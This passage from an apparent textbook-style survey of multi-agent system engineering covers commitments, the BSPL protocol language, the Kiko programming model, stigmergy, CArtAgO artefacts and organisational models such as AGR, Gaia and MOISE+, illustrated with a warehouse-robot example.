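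FIPA's explanatory text makes an accepted bid binding, but its logic does not. Under the protocol, a robot acquires a commitment to do the job once the dispatcher accepts its bid. In the library, "accept-proposal" only informs the robot that the dispatcher intends it to do the job, which places the robot under no obligation.

### Commitments that others can check

Singh and others define a message by how it changes agents' public obligations to each other, whatever the agents believe. Similarly, someone at an auction who raises a hand without intending to bid may still have to pay for the painting.

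The usual notation for a social commitment is:

C(debtor, creditor, condition, result)

The debtor owes the creditor the result if the condition comes true. When robot 3 bids for box 7 and offers delivery by 14:30, it creates this commitment:

C(robot 3, dispatcher, job awarded, box 7 at the dock by 14:30)

| Time | Event | State of the commitment |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | Robot 3 sends its bid | Created, but still conditional |
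| 14:02 | The dispatcher awards the job | The condition holds, so robot 3 now owes the delivery |
| 14:25 | The scanner at the dock registers box 7 | Discharged |
| 14:30 | The deadline passes without a scan | Violated, if there was no scan at 14:25 |

If the dispatcher had chosen robot 5, the condition would never have come true and robot 3's commitment would have lapsed with no one at fault. The dispatcher can also release robot 3 from the commitment, or robot 3 can pass the job to another robot if the rules allow it.

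Every step in the table is a message or a scan, so an outsider can use the logs to check whether robot 3 met its commitment, without knowing anything about its program. The approach works for a BDI agent, a simple script or a person with a radio. However, the commitment must be written carefully, because without the deadline robot 3 could delay forever without violating it.

A harder problem arises when messages cross. If robot 3 withdraws its bid just as the dispatcher awards it the job, robot 3 believes it owes nothing while the dispatcher expects a delivery. A central register of commitments would resolve the disagreement, but the system would then depend on one component that everyone has to trust. *Kiko* (Christie, Singh and Chopra, 2023) criticises earlier work on commitments for either relying on such a register or not dealing properly with delayed messages. Its own solution starts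 from the information in the messages.

### A purchase without a fixed sequence

Protocols such as the contract net prescribe an order: first the call, then the bids, then the award. Munindar Singh's Blindingly Simple Protocol Language (BSPL) prescribes none. For each message, the designer states which pieces of information, or parameters, the sender must already know ("in") and which ones the message itself fixes ("out"). Here is a small protocol with which the warehouse could buy packing tape:

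| Message | From and to | Must know (in) | Fixes (out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | Buyer to seller | – | order number, item |
| Quote | Seller to buyer | order number, item | price |
| Accept | Buyer to seller | order number, item, price | decision, acceptance |
| Decline | Buyer to seller | order number, price | decision |
| Address | Buyer to shipper | order number, acceptance | address |
| Hand over | Seller to shipper | order number, item, acceptance | parcel |
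| Deliver | Shipper to buyer | order number, address, parcel | delivery |

The order number is the key that identifies each run of the protocol. Within a run, each parameter can have only one value. If the buyer asks for tape under order 10, a quote for labels under order 10 is invalid, but a quote for labels under order 11 may belong to another run. "Accept" and "Decline" both set the decision parameter, so the buyer can send only one of them for each order.

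Some messages still have to precede others. The seller cannot quote before it learns the item from "Ask". But the shipper needs the address from the buyer and the parcel from the seller, and these can arrive in either order. A protocol based on sequences would have to list both orders or make one party wait unnecessarily. In BSPL, the shipper may send "Deliver" as soon as it has both.

Each agent can therefore check its next message against its own record of what it has sent and received. It needs neither a central referee nor a network that delivers messages in order. A second copy of a message adds no information, so an agent can safely resend any message that may have been lost.

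A third marking, "nil", covers information that the sender must not yet have. Christie and colleagues use it to let a seller withdraw a quote, by allowing the buyer to buy only if it does not know of a withdrawal. If the withdrawal arrives before the quote, the buyer never gets the option to buy. If the buyer's acceptance and the seller's withdrawal cross in transit, both are valid, because neither sender knew about the other message. The protocol does not determine whether the seller must still deliver. It also does not oblige the shipper to send "Deliver", since a parameter list only determines when a message is allowed. BSPL and commitments therefore answer different parts of the objection to FIPA. Observers can use BSPL to check whether a message was permissible, and commitments to check whether an agent fulfilled what it committed to.

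### Programming against the protocol

Kiko is a Python-based programming model for agents that follow BSPL protocols. A generic component, the adapter, stores the agent's message history, works out which messages the agent could send next, and presents them as partly completed forms. For example, after "Ask" arrives, the seller's adapter offers a "Quote" form with the order number and item filled in and the price blank. The programmer writes a function, called a decision maker, that fills in the price. The adapter then checks the message and sends it.

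Decision makers can look at several forms together. If the warehouse has asked three sellers for tape, one function can accept the cheapest quote and decline the other two. The adapter sends either all three answers or none. If the programmer mistakenly accepts and declines the same quote, the adapter blocks the whole set, because sending just one of the conflicting messages would leave the business decision to the software.

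This separation also limits the work when a protocol changes. In one of the paper's examples, a buyer who used to pay the seller directly begins to pay through a bank. The seller's adapter offers the delivery form once it receives information about the payment, regardless of the sender, so the seller's decision maker doesn't need to change.

Christie and colleagues prove that agents built this way can reach only states that the protocol allows. They also prove that suitable decision makers could produce any run the protocol allows, provided all messages arrive. Neither proof ensures that agents make good decisions. In one of the paper's listings, a decision maker picks its price at random between 20 and 100 and still complies with the protocol. Christie and colleagues leave a performance comparison with conventional systems to later work, and Kiko does not yet handle application-level failures,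 such as a shipper that never delivers.

They also argue that programmers previously lacked such a tool. In their view, FIPA's protocols are outdated and cover only a few patterns, while Jason and JaCaMo support an agent's reasoning but not protocols. JaCaMo programmers do build contract nets, but they must themselves spread the rules over the agents' plans and the shared artefacts.

### Building roles out of interactions

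Kiko starts from a finished protocol, so somebody must first decide which protocols a system needs and which agents take part in them. In the early 2000s, Mathieu, Routier and Secq developed the RIO (Roles, Interactions and Organizations) methodology in Lille to guide these decisions. Kinny and Georgeff's method begins with roles and then identifies the messages they need. *RIO* instead starts with interactions and assembles roles from them in four stages.

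First, the designer draws each protocol as a graph of messages between "micro-roles", the parts that agents play in that one conversation. Second, the designer groups micro-roles that belong together into composite roles. A composite role for managing office supplies, for example, combines the buyer from the protocol for finding suppliers with the storekeeper from the protocol for handing out stationery. Third, the designer combines composite roles into an abstract agent, such as a laboratory secretary that manages both office supplies and travel expenses. The designer also sets how many such agents the system may contain and which organisation each one uses to find its partners. Finally, the designer assigns these abstract agents to running ones and chooses the code for their skills.

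The first two stages produce parts that other projects can reuse, while the last two are specific to one application. In the warehouse, a picker would combine the bidder micro-role from the contract net with the receiver micro-role from a protocol for reassigning jobs. A charging robot could reuse the receiver without the bidder.

A drawing of a protocol is easy to misread, so RIO turns it into code. Mathieu, Routier and Secq show this for FIPA's contract net in *Toward a pragmatic methodology for open multi-agent systems*. They specify one initiator, at least one participant and three skills: bidding, choosing and doing the job. The bidding skill, for example, takes a call for proposals and produces a proposal, a refusal or a "not understood" message. A program uses this specification to generate a separate view of the conversation for each micro-role. Each view is a coloured Petri net,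 a diagram in which typed tokens move from place to place. Here, the types represent kinds of message. The program then converts each net into a Java class, which a running agent can load as a new skill.

Mathieu and colleagues acknowledge that agents lose some autonomy because the rules of conversation are fixed. But the fixed rules make the system more predictable and spare developers from writing the code that handles message flow. A RIO graph still prescribes sequences, so the shipper's two inputs would take more work to specify in RIO than in BSPL.

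RIO's designers recommend an analysis before the method begins, perhaps with the role-based methodology Gaia, to identify the entities and processes involved. The two papers illustrate the method with the secretary and the contract net but do not report a completed application, so they do not show how much work it saves. Researchers in Lille kept the idea of starting from interactions in IODA, a later method for building simulations.

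### When agents talk in sentences

LLM agents can communicate without performatives. A dispatcher agent might write to robot 3, "Could you get box 7 if you're nearby? Otherwise I'll try robot 4." This could be a request, a call for bids or just a question about the robot's position, and the receiving model has to work out which. *Beyond Self-Talk* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) points out that the older languages made commitments and obligations easy for a program to follow, but their small vocabularies and brittle parsers did not suit open-ended tasks. An LLM agent can report that a carton is leaking even if no designer planned a message about leaks.

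The disadvantage appears when robot 3 replies, "Sure, should be fine." This may be a binding bid, or it may only mean that the job looks feasible. To record a commitment, a program would first have to classify the sentence, as ChatBDI's translator does, but the sentence is vague enough that two careful people could disagree about it. FIPA's definitions would not help, because it is even harder to say what an LLM agent believes than what a BDI agent believes. Commitments look more promising because they depend only on public events, but the agents need an unambiguous way to create them.

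Companies have meanwhile standardised how agents send each other such sentences. Google developed the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) so that agents from different vendors and frameworks can work together. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) compares A2A with eight other protocols, including the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools and data.

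By their account, A2A standardises several things that free conversation lacks. Each agent describes itself in an Agent Card, a small structured file that other agents can find at a standard address on the owner's website, receive privately or look up in a registry. Agents organise work into tasks that persist over many messages, so a haulier's agent can ask about the size of a parcel without losing track of the job. They can exchange text, files and structured data, and send updates during long tasks.

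Sander and colleagues classify nine protocols by five features: whom an agent communicates with, what kind of data it sends, whether a session has a memory, how agents find each other, and how flexible the message formats are. None of these features concerns what a message means or what it obliges anyone to do, and the researchers leave policies and norms to future versions of the classification. They report that privacy safeguards, compliance checks and policy enforcement are largely absent from all nine protocols. They selected the protocols in July 2025, so they may have missed later additions to A2A.

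As described, A2A gives the warehouse and the haulier a shared record of a task but no rule for interpreting it. If the haulier's agent writes "we can collect on Friday" and no lorry comes, the record contains the sentence and the date. Whether the sentence was an offer, a forecast or a promise depends on an agreement outside the protocol. FIPA at least had separate labels for proposing, agreeing and informing, though it defined them in terms that nobody could check.

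Two of the nine protocols, Agora and the Agent Network Protocol, let agents negotiate a format at run time. In Agora, agents begin in ordinary language and can then agree on a written description of a more efficient protocol for later exchanges. Negotiation takes time and computation. Sander and colleagues expect a stack of specialised protocols instead of one that does everything. An agreed format does not by itself create obligations either, but the written description would be a natural place to state them.

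A BSPL-style protocol could be one layer of such a stack. It needs little from the channel below it, so A2A could probably carry its messages. An LLM could replace a Kiko decision maker, reading the seller's plain-language explanations and then filling in a price or a decision on a form. The adapter would stop the LLM from accepting and declining the same quote, whatever it wrote, but would not stop it from paying far too much.

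## The environment viewpoint: shared resources and indirect coordination

A robot that finds aisle 1 blocked could message each of the nine others or mark the aisle on a shared map. If it uses the map, it doesn't need a list of which robots are working, and a robot that leaves the charger an hour later can still find the mark. But somebody has to design the map first and decide who can read it, who can write on it and how long a mark lasts.

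### Two ideas of the environment

In the older sense of the word, an agent's environment is everything outside the agent. In a survey of how agents and environments interact, Kesäniemi and Terziyan illustrate this with a short program from Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook. The program gives each agent its percepts, collects the agents' actions, updates the state of the world and repeats. To the agent's designer, the environment is a black box that takes in actions and returns percepts. This approach suits a robot in a building that other people own and run, because the robot's designer can't change the building.

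Weyns, Omicini and Odell (2007), in *Environment as a first class abstraction in multiagent systems*, treat the environment as a part of the system that engineers design. It still provides the conditions for agents to exist, but it also mediates their interactions and their access to resources. The environment still includes the outside world, in the form of existing hardware, networks and databases, such as the wireless network in the warehouse. The paper calls this the deployment context. Engineers build the application environment on top of it, which in the warehouse includes the map with the marks.

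Engineers can choose how much of this second part to build. Without it, a robot has to record a pick by sending commands to the stock database in the database's own language. A thin layer can offer the robot a simple "record pick" action and translate it into those commands, which is roughly what most agent platforms of the time provided. A thicker layer also regulates how agents affect each other, for example by holding one robot at a crossing while another passes.

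A designer who builds the thicker layer must decide what agents can perceive. An agent's beliefs are private, but Weyns and colleagues want agents to be able to inspect the environment, though usually only locally. A robot might see only the marks in its own half of the hall, which saves bandwidth. Limits can also protect information, as in an electronic marketplace where agents can follow only the auctions they have registered for.

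The designer must also decide what happens when agents act. In 1996, Ferber and Müller proposed separating an agent's attempt to act from the effect of that attempt. If two robots reach for the last box, the environment determines the result from both attempts, the current state and its own rules. If each robot's program determined the result of its own action, each might record that it had taken the box.

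Some of those rules come from the setting. For example, two vehicles can't occupy the same spot. The designer chooses others, such as a limit of four robots per aisle. The environment can apply rules to messages too, much as a Kiko adapter blocks a message that breaks the protocol. Finally, it can run processes that no agent controls, and coordination through marks depends on one of these.

### Coordination through traces

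Stigmergy is coordination through traces that agents leave in their shared surroundings. Ants do this with scent. Software agents can do it with digital pheromones, which are numbers attached to places on a map. A pheromone's value grows when agents add to it, may spread to neighbouring places, and evaporates over time. Agents reinforce useful information, and the environment removes information that no agent has confirmed recently.

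Suppose a trip from the shelves to the dock takes two minutes through aisle 1 and four minutes through aisle 2. The ten robots choose an aisle every four minutes, and each leaves one mark per completed trip. A robot in aisle 1 therefore leaves two marks per round, and a robot in aisle 2 leaves one. Half the old marks evaporate each round:

new marks = ½ × old marks + marks from this round's trips

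In the first round, the robots split evenly. After that, they choose each aisle in proportion to its marks, so if aisle 1 has two thirds of the marks, it gets two thirds of the robots on average. After round 4, a carton blocks aisle 1. Robots that try it lose the round and leave no marks.

| Round | Marks in aisle 1 | Marks in aisle 2 | Robots choosing aisle 1 next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 67% |
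| 2 | 18.3 | 5.8 | 76% |
| 3 | 24.3 | 5.3 | 82% |
| 4 | 28.6 | 4.5 | 86% |
| 5 (blocked) | 14.3 | 3.6 | 80% |
| 6 (blocked) | 7.1 | 3.8 | 65% |
| 7 (blocked) | 3.6 | 5.4 | 40% |

Most robots end up in the shorter aisle because trips there finish sooner and leave more marks, although no robot compares the two aisles or measures a trip. After the blockage, most robots switch within three rounds, or 12 minutes. Without evaporation, aisle 1 would have collected 54 marks by then and kept them, and the switch would take thirteen rounds. Faster evaporation would shorten the delay further, but it would also make the robots react to a short run of bad luck.

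Robots still keep driving into the carton for twelve minutes, which is a long time. A single message from the first robot to find it would work faster, provided it reached every robot. The marks also draw robots into the short aisle however crowded it is, so they could cause the kind of jam that Lacomme's caution about collective behaviour suggests. A mark that warns robots off would deal with both problems.

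Weyns and colleagues describe a control system for driverless transport vehicles that uses such warnings. A research group in Leuven developed it with Egemin, a manufacturer of warehouse automation. The vehicles can change the building only by picking up and dropping loads, so the engineers gave their agents a virtual environment, a map on which to leave marks. An agent that meets congestion marks that stretch of the map with a penalty, which fades over time. Other agents add the penalty to the usual driving time when they choose a route.

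Agents use the same map to prevent collisions. Before moving, an agent marks the floor area its vehicle will cover. If two agents' marked areas overlap, the priorities of the loads and vehicles determine which vehicle moves first.

The map also replaces the auction. Each waiting load has an agent that spreads an attracting field across the map, while the vehicles' agents spread repelling fields so that they don't all head for the same load. An idle vehicle follows the combined field, and the assignment can change until a vehicle picks up the load. If a vehicle breaks down before the pickup, another can take over, whereas under the contract net the job stayed with robot 3 after it broke down. However, no vehicle promises to collect a load, which is a problem for a customer who needs a guaranteed time.

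Each vehicle and each stationary computer keeps its own version of the virtual environment, with no central copy, and vehicles exchange traffic information when they come near each other. A vehicle may therefore plan its route around a jam that has already cleared, but evaporation limits how long such outdated information can last. The project shows that engineers can build a realistic transport system around a shared environment. Weyns and colleagues do not compare it with a system in which the vehicles only exchange messages, so the case doesn't show how much the shared environment improves deliveries.

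### Artefacts and CArtAgO

Agents use maps, stock lists and job terminals, which have no goals. The agents-and-artefacts model therefore treats these as artefacts, a second basic kind of component alongside agents. *Environment Programming in Multi-Agent Systems* (Ricci, Piunti and Viroli, 2011) presents CArtAgO, a Java framework for building artefacts that agents can create, share and use while the system runs. CArtAgO is the environment part of JaCaMo.

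In *Engineering Agent-Oriented Technologies and Programming Languages for Computer Programming and Software Development*, Santi (2013) explains the parts of an artefact. Operations are the things an agent can do with it. Observable properties are values that agents can perceive and that may change over time. Signals report passing events. Artefacts belong to workspaces, which agents can join and leave and which may extend over several computers. The warehouse's stock list might look like this:

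```
workspace     hall
artefact      stock_list
  property    stock(tape, 2)
  operation   take(Item)
  operation   restock(Item, Number)
  signal      shortage(Item)
```

Robot 1 joins the workspace and focuses on the list, meaning that it asks to observe the list. It now believes that there are two rolls of tape. When robot 2 takes one, the property and robot 1's belief both change to 1, without any message between the robots. Robots 1 and 3 then both try to take the last roll. CArtAgO runs the operations one at a time. Robot 1's runs first and gets the tape, so robot 3's action fails. In Jason, that failure can trigger another plan, just as the fallen carton did.

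The list then emits the shortage signal. A robot that focuses on the list a minute later will see that the stock is zero but will have missed the signal, so a designer should use a property for anything that latecomers need to know. Robot 4 has not focused on the list. It can still take items, but it doesn't have to process every change in the stock of goods it never handles.

Before artefacts, programmers usually wrote the whole environment as one block. Santi gives the example of Jason's standard environment, a single Java class in which one method carries out every external action of every agent. An engineer who installs an automatic door has to edit that method. With artefacts, the door comes with its own operations, and a robot that enters its workspace gains new actions. An artefact can also have a machine-readable manual that explains what it is for and how to use it. This would help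 the contractor's robots, whose programmers had never seen the door.

The stock list may reject a request for tape when there is none, but it is not an agent, because it follows a fixed rule and has no goals of its own. The fixed rule also makes it predictable, which agents need when they plan. Santi's example is the blackboard, a shared store where programs leave information for others without needing to know who will read it. If a language offers only agents, the programmer has to write the blackboard as one, with a reasoning cycle and a way of answering messages, although it pursues no goal.

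The distinction is less sharp when an artefact does something by itself. Marks evaporate without any agent touching them, yet hardly anyone would call a mark an agent. Having a goal is therefore a better test than being active, but it doesn't settle every case. A designer could describe a thermostat that keeps a room at 20 degrees as having either a goal or a fixed function. In such cases, the useful test is probably whether other parts of the system need to negotiate with the component or can simply operate it.

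### What the methodologies leave out

In *Environment in Agent-Oriented Software Engineering Methodologies* (2009), Molesini, Omicini and Viroli sorted eleven methodologies by how they treat the environment:

| Support | Methodologies | What the designer does |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | ADELFE, SODA, OperA+Environment | Describes the existing environment and designs new parts |
| Weak | Gaia, PASSI, MESSAGE, INGENIAS, Prometheus, ROADMAP | Describes an environment that already exists |
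| None | Tropos, MaSE | Represents resources through actors or agents, if at all |

Prometheus counts as weak on the environment. Designers using it start by recording what the system can sense and do, but it has no concept for building a shared map. In Tropos, a "resource" is something that one actor wants and another can deliver, so a stock list that everyone uses has no natural place. MaSE requires a separate role for every database or user interface, and agents fill all the roles, so databases and interfaces are also modelled as agents.

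Support for modelling space is even weaker. Only SODA, with workspaces, and ROADMAP, with a hierarchy of zones, have explicit concepts for where things are, while ADELFE covers location only implicitly. A team using one of the other eight can describe a robot and a charging point but has no standard way to express that the robot can reach only the charging points on its own floor.

Molesini and colleagues also propose a way to add the environment to a method that lacks it. During requirements, the designer identifies existing systems that the new one must work with, such as the stock database; things that only provide a function, such as a job terminal; and constraints on space, such as a cold store that some robots can't enter. In analysis, the first two become artefacts, each with operations, instructions and a description of its purpose. The constraints become workspaces. In design, the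 team specifies how agents and artefacts interact.

These steps bring a method such as Tropos up to weak support. For strong support, the team also designs new artefacts, some of which it may discover late. For example, a team that decides to have four robots carry a long crate together may only then realise that the robots need a shared artefact to synchronise their movements, unless they use a message protocol instead. Molesini and colleagues recommend ordinary object-oriented techniques for designing the inside of an artefact, because no methods specific to this existed at the time.

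The hardest step is recognising which things in the requirements are not agents. ADELFE, which Bernon and colleagues helped develop, first separates active from passive things and then treats active things without a goal as objects. Evaporating marks would count as objects under this test because they are active but have no goal.

Molesini and colleagues work through Tropos and Gaia on paper and leave applications to later work. Two of them also helped develop SODA, which is in their top group and already uses the artefacts and workspaces they recommend. They stress that the classification measures only how well a method handles the environment, and they are right to, because by their own account SODA covers requirements gathering too thinly, while Tropos is strong there. The proposal's main attraction is that a team can keep a method it knows and add a few steps.

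### Bodies and roles in AGRE

A workspace records which agents and artefacts are together, but not where in the hall a robot stands or what position it holds in the organisation. *AGRE* (Ferber, Michel and Baez-Barranco, 2004) represents both in one model. It adds the environment (the E) to AGR, which describes organisations through agents, groups and roles.

Their solution treats a group and a stretch of floor as two kinds of space. An agent acts in a group through a role and in a physical area through a body. Robot 3 could have a body in the main hall and the role of bidder in the dispatch group. It requests the role from the organisation to enter the group, and the body from the physical world to enter the hall. The request for a body includes a starting location and the robot's authorisation. The type of body determines which actions the robot can take in the hall, such as moving or grasping,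 and the type of role determines what it can do in the group.

An agent can have many roles but only one body in each physical world, because it can't be in two places at once. Ferber and colleagues allow an exception where two areas overlap. A supervisor program may have a role but no body.

The combination can expose problems that would not show up on a plan of the building or an organisation chart. In AGRE, two agents can communicate only if they have roles in the same group. If the contractor's robot has a body in the hall but no role in any group, it can block an aisle and no other agent can ask it to move. A designer could find this gap by listing every agent that has a body in the hall but shares no group with the others.

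Ferber and colleagues complain that AGR leaves out things that are not agents, such as documents and objects to grasp. But their diagram of AGRE's main concepts has no element for such objects, so AGRE improves the treatment of space more than the treatment of resources. They propose a model and a notation but do not test them in an application. Santi reports that two later models, AGREEN and MASQ, extended the idea to institutions.

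### Tools, shared files and the edge of the system

An LLM agent acts on its environment through tools, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024, is a common way to connect agents to them. *Survey of LLM Agent Communication with MCP* (Sarkar and Sarkar, 2025) explains that developers previously had to write separate code for each combination of model and tool. Connecting five models to eight tools could take forty connectors. With a common protocol, each model and each tool needs only one connector, for a total of thirteen.

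In the protocol, a host program runs the agent and contains a client for each server it connects to. A server for the stock database might offer a tool called "take item". The client requests the server's list of tools, which includes a name, a description and a list of inputs for each. The host adds these to the model's input. When the model selects a tool, the client passes the call to the server and returns the result.

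Much of this resembles CArtAgO. A tool corresponds to an operation, and its description to a short manual. Servers can also offer data, which correspond to observable properties, and send notifications when the data change. But a robot programmed in Jason automatically updates its beliefs when a property changes, while an LLM agent learns of the change only if the host puts it into the text. MCP also differs in standardising the connection but not the shared state behind it, so if two agents try to take the last roll of tape, the outcome depends on the server's code.

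Agents can also share a folder of files, which then works as a blackboard. Suppose two LLM agents read the same file of notes, and each adds a note and saves the whole file. The second save erases the first agent's note. An "add note" operation that handles one request at a time would prevent this. Shared notes also don't disappear on their own. "Aisle 1 is blocked" may stay in the file for weeks, and an agent that reads it has no reason to doubt it unless the note has a date. The designer could give each note an expiry time, or have the environment delete notes that no agent has confirmed for an hour.

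In both cases, the designer could instead put the rule in every agent's instructions, for example "always check for new notes before saving", but if ten agents save files all day, one will eventually break it. A rule that must always hold is safer in the environment, like the battery rule in the job terminals.

This matters most where the system meets the outside world. An LLM agent usually can't tell from a tool's name whether it moves a simulated robot or a real one, so the agent relies on its instructions and on clues in the results. If the instructions are wrong, only a barrier in the environment, such as a network with no route to the outside, will reliably keep the agent's actions inside the test. Suppose a security team tells an agent to break into a simulated company network, but a configuration error has connected the test to the internet. The agent could follow its instructions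 exactly and break into a real company's systems.

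## The organisation viewpoint: roles, groups and norms

A network with no route to the outside restricts every agent equally, but many rules depend on who is acting. For example, the shift supervisor is allowed to take a job away from a robot, but a picker is not, even if both run the same program. To write such a rule, a designer has to describe positions separately from the agents that fill them.

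### The case against starting from agents

Ferber, Gutknecht and Michel (2003), in *From Agents to Organizations*, object to describing a system through the mental states of its agents, an approach they call agent-centred. They find the same assumptions behind most early work and FIPA's standards: any agent may contact any other, and each agent offers its services to all the rest and must decide for itself whom to keep out.

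In a warehouse built on these assumptions, the contractor's robot could flood the dispatcher with false bids, so every agent would have to check every sender itself. Programmers of ordinary software group related parts into modules and hide the inner parts from the rest of the program, but an agent-centred platform has no such boundaries. Ferber and colleagues also repeat Nicholas Jennings's point that outcomes are very hard to predict when agents interact so freely. Another drawback is that the agents can only understand each other if they share a language and have similar designs.

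A programmer can still secure an agent-centred system by giving each robot a list of permitted senders. But ten robots then have ten lists, and somebody has to update all of them whenever a robot joins or leaves.

Their alternative follows three principles. A description of an organisation specifies what its members should do but not how, so it contains no code for an agent to run. It does not mention beliefs, goals or intentions. It also divides the system into groups whose structure outsiders cannot see. They defend the ban on mental states, the boldest of the three, by comparing an ant colony with a company. Both are organisations, and an observer far enough away could not tell which has members that think. A warehouse manager could therefore fill the position of picker with a BDI agent, a short script or a person without changing the description.

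### Agents, groups and roles

AGR, their own model and the basis of AGRE, connects its three concepts with a few rules:

- Every agent belongs to at least one group and plays at least one role there.
- Two agents may exchange messages only if they belong to the same group.
- A role exists only inside a group, and an agent has to request it.
- An agent may play several roles, and several agents may play the same role.

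The rule about messages shapes the whole design. In their example of online trade, clients and a broker form one group, while suppliers and the same broker form another, so suppliers cannot send messages directly to clients. A client asks the broker for a product, the broker calls for proposals among the suppliers, and the client picks one. The client and the chosen supplier then enter a new group as buyer and seller, where they can exchange messages and sign a contract.

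Under the same rule, an agent outside a group can't ask its members for permission to join, because it shares no group with them. Ferber and colleagues solve this with an entrance group, which any agent may enter as a candidate. A gatekeeper that belongs to both groups checks the candidate and gives it an authorisation. In the warehouse, the contractor's robot would have to pass this check before it could send its first bid.

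Two robots that share no group can't message each other, but they can still influence each other through marks on a shared map. A designer who relies on groups to keep information secret therefore has to check the environment too.

AGR also lets a designer link roles. A correspondence means that an agent playing one role automatically plays another, as when the delegate of a small group represents it in a larger one. A dependence makes one role a condition for another, so that only a researcher in a laboratory can become its director. AGR has no link that prevents an agent from playing two roles, such as author and reviewer of the same paper, although a gatekeeper could still turn away an author who wants to review.

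In *Agent/Group/Roles*, a companion paper for modellers, Ferber, Gutknecht and Michel (2003) note that researchers had long simulated organisations with agent-centred systems, in which the organisation was part of the model but did not exist in the software. They suggest that groups can also hold rival models of the same reality, each closed to the others.

The usual reply is that an organisation works only if its members know their roles, understand the common plan and have some reason to follow it. Ants need none of this, because evolution has fitted their behaviour to the colony. But a warehouse may change its rules and expect its robots to comply the next day, and a robot that can't read the rules needs a programmer to change its code.

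Ferber and colleagues partly accept this. They expect designers to describe the organisation first and then match the agents' abilities to it. That order seems right for a system that will admit agents from several makers, but it means that a description can be complete and consistent and still require something that none of the available agents can do.

### What a Gaia role contains

AGR barely specifies what a role contains. Gaia, a methodology for analysis and design, defines that content. Wooldridge, Jennings and Kinny presented its first version in *A Methodology for Agent-Oriented Analysis and Design* (1999), which proposed treating a system as an artificial organisation. *The Gaia Methodology for Agent-Oriented Analysis and Design* (2000), the journal article, introduced the name.

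Their main example comes from British Telecom, where several departments work together to give a customer a price for a network connection. One role, the quote manager, oversees the process. Its schema looks like this in plain words:

| Part of the schema | Entry for the quote manager |
|---|---|
| Protocols | Vet the customer; get the requirements; cost a standard service; check that a service is legal; cost a bespoke service |
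| Permissions | Read the customer's details, requirements and credit rating, and the result of the legal check; generate the quote |
| Liveness | The order of work, given below |
| Safety | No quote for a customer with bad credit; no quote for an illegal service |

Liveness and safety together make up the role's responsibilities. A liveness condition says what the agent must get done, and a safety condition says what must hold the whole time. Wooldridge and colleagues write liveness as an expression, here with shortened names:

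```
quote = (vet || requirements)
      | (vet || requirements) . cost
cost  = standard | (legality || bespoke)
```

The double bar means that two things may happen in parallel, the single bar means a choice, and the dot means "followed by". So the quote manager vets the customer while it collects the requirements. It then either stops or works out a cost, which it can do at once for a standard service. For a bespoke service, the lawyers check the plan while the designers are still drawing it.

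The liveness expression doesn't specify when to stop, so a quote manager could learn that a customer has bad credit and still set the designers to work. That would waste some design time, but the safety condition guarantees that the customer gets no quote. To avoid the waste as well, the system's designer has to write a more detailed liveness expression.

Another of their roles keeps an office coffee machine full, and its expression repeats four steps for ever: fill the pot, tell the workers, check the stock, and wait until the pot is empty. The 1999 version lists all four as protocols, although an agent can compare the stock with a threshold on its own. The 2000 version separates such steps from protocols and calls them activities. Permissions cover only information, so the schema cannot include a budget or an allowance of working hours, which a human job description would usually mention.

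Design turns the roles into three further models. The agent model combines roles into types of agent and specifies how many of each will run. At British Telecom, one customer service agent fills both the quote manager role and the customer-facing role, while between three and ten agents vet customers. Combining roles saves computing power but makes the agent harder to understand. The services model lists the blocks of work that each agent performs, with their inputs, outputs and the conditions that hold before and after. Vetting, for instance, takes the customer's details and returns a credit rating. The acquaintance model is a graph of which types of agent send messages to which others. It omits the content of the messages and is mainly used to reveal bottlenecks. Requests for vetting, legal checks and designs all start from the single customer service agent, so a designer would look for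 a bottleneck there first.

Gaia stops at this point and leaves the internal design of each agent to other methods. Wooldridge and colleagues intended it for systems of fewer than a hundred agents that serve one overall aim, even when this disadvantages individual agents, and they exclude true conflicts of interest. This description covers ten robots with one owner but not a contractor who is paid per delivery.

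### Rules for agents with their own interests

In *Organisational Abstractions for the Analysis and Design of Multi-Agent Systems*, Zambonelli, Jennings and Wooldridge argue that roles alone are not enough for an open system, where unknown agents come and go and may act in their own interest. Their example is a scientific conference, where an author might try to review his own paper and a programme committee member might try to do fewer reviews than the others. The rule against reviewing one's own paper belongs to neither the author's role nor the reviewer's, because each role is acceptable on its own and the rule only forbids holding both for the same paper.

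Organisational rules apply across roles and protocols. In *Gaia Organizational Rules Example*, an arrow from "review collector" to "do programme" means that an agent can take the role of setting the programme only after an agent has played the role of collecting the reviews. Similar rules can require that a protocol run only once, or that one protocol come before another.

The second addition is the organisational structure, meaning who controls whom and who deals with whom. The first version of Gaia had no separate step for choosing this structure, so the team fixed it implicitly when it listed the roles. At a small conference, the chair hands the papers directly to the committee. At a large one, the chair divides them among the committee members, who each look for outside reviewers. If the team fixes the roles for a small conference during the analysis, it has to redo the analysis when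 the conference grows. Zambonelli and colleagues want the analysis to end with provisional roles, provisional protocols and the rules. The team then chooses the structure and derives the complete list of roles from it.

Their other example, a painting line with four stages, shows why a designer might not copy the organisation that already exists. In the obvious design, where each stage deals only with its neighbours, news of a fault at the first stage has to pass through two others to reach the last. That may take too long when wet paint is moving down the line. A coordinator that talks to all four stages would be faster, but the line would then depend on it.

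The third addition is organisational patterns, a catalogue of common structures that designers could reuse. The paper does not yet provide this catalogue. *Developing multiagent systems* (Zambonelli, Jennings and Wooldridge, 2003) extends Gaia to open systems and makes the rules and structures part of the method.

Zambonelli and colleagues criticise AGR, under its older name Aalaadin, for treating an organisation as little more than a collection of roles. The lack of a link between the author and reviewer roles in AGR supports their criticism. However, writing down a rule against self-review does not enforce it. Gaia ends with a specification, so a programmer still has to decide which part of the running system will check the rule.

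### MOISE+: structure, goals and duties

MOISE+ is a model of organisations that software can read while a system runs, and JaCaMo uses its successor for the organisation part of a program. Hübner, Sichman and Boissier (2002), in *A Model for the Structural, Functional, and Deontic Specification of Organizations*, noted that some earlier models described roles and others described shared plans. Agents that have only plans lack guidance when no plan fits, while those that have only roles must work out how to cooperate each time, since their solutions aren't kept. MOISE+ has one specification for roles, another for shared plans and a third that connects them.

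The structural specification defines roles, links and groups. A role can inherit from another, so everything that holds for a football player also holds for an attacker. The three kinds of link, from strongest to weakest, are authority over another role, the right to communicate with it and the right to know about it, and each includes the weaker ones. Each group has a minimum and a maximum number of agents per role, and designers can combine these limits across groups. In the football team example, a leader is optional in both the defence and the attack, but the team as a whole needs exactly one, so the leader may play in either group.

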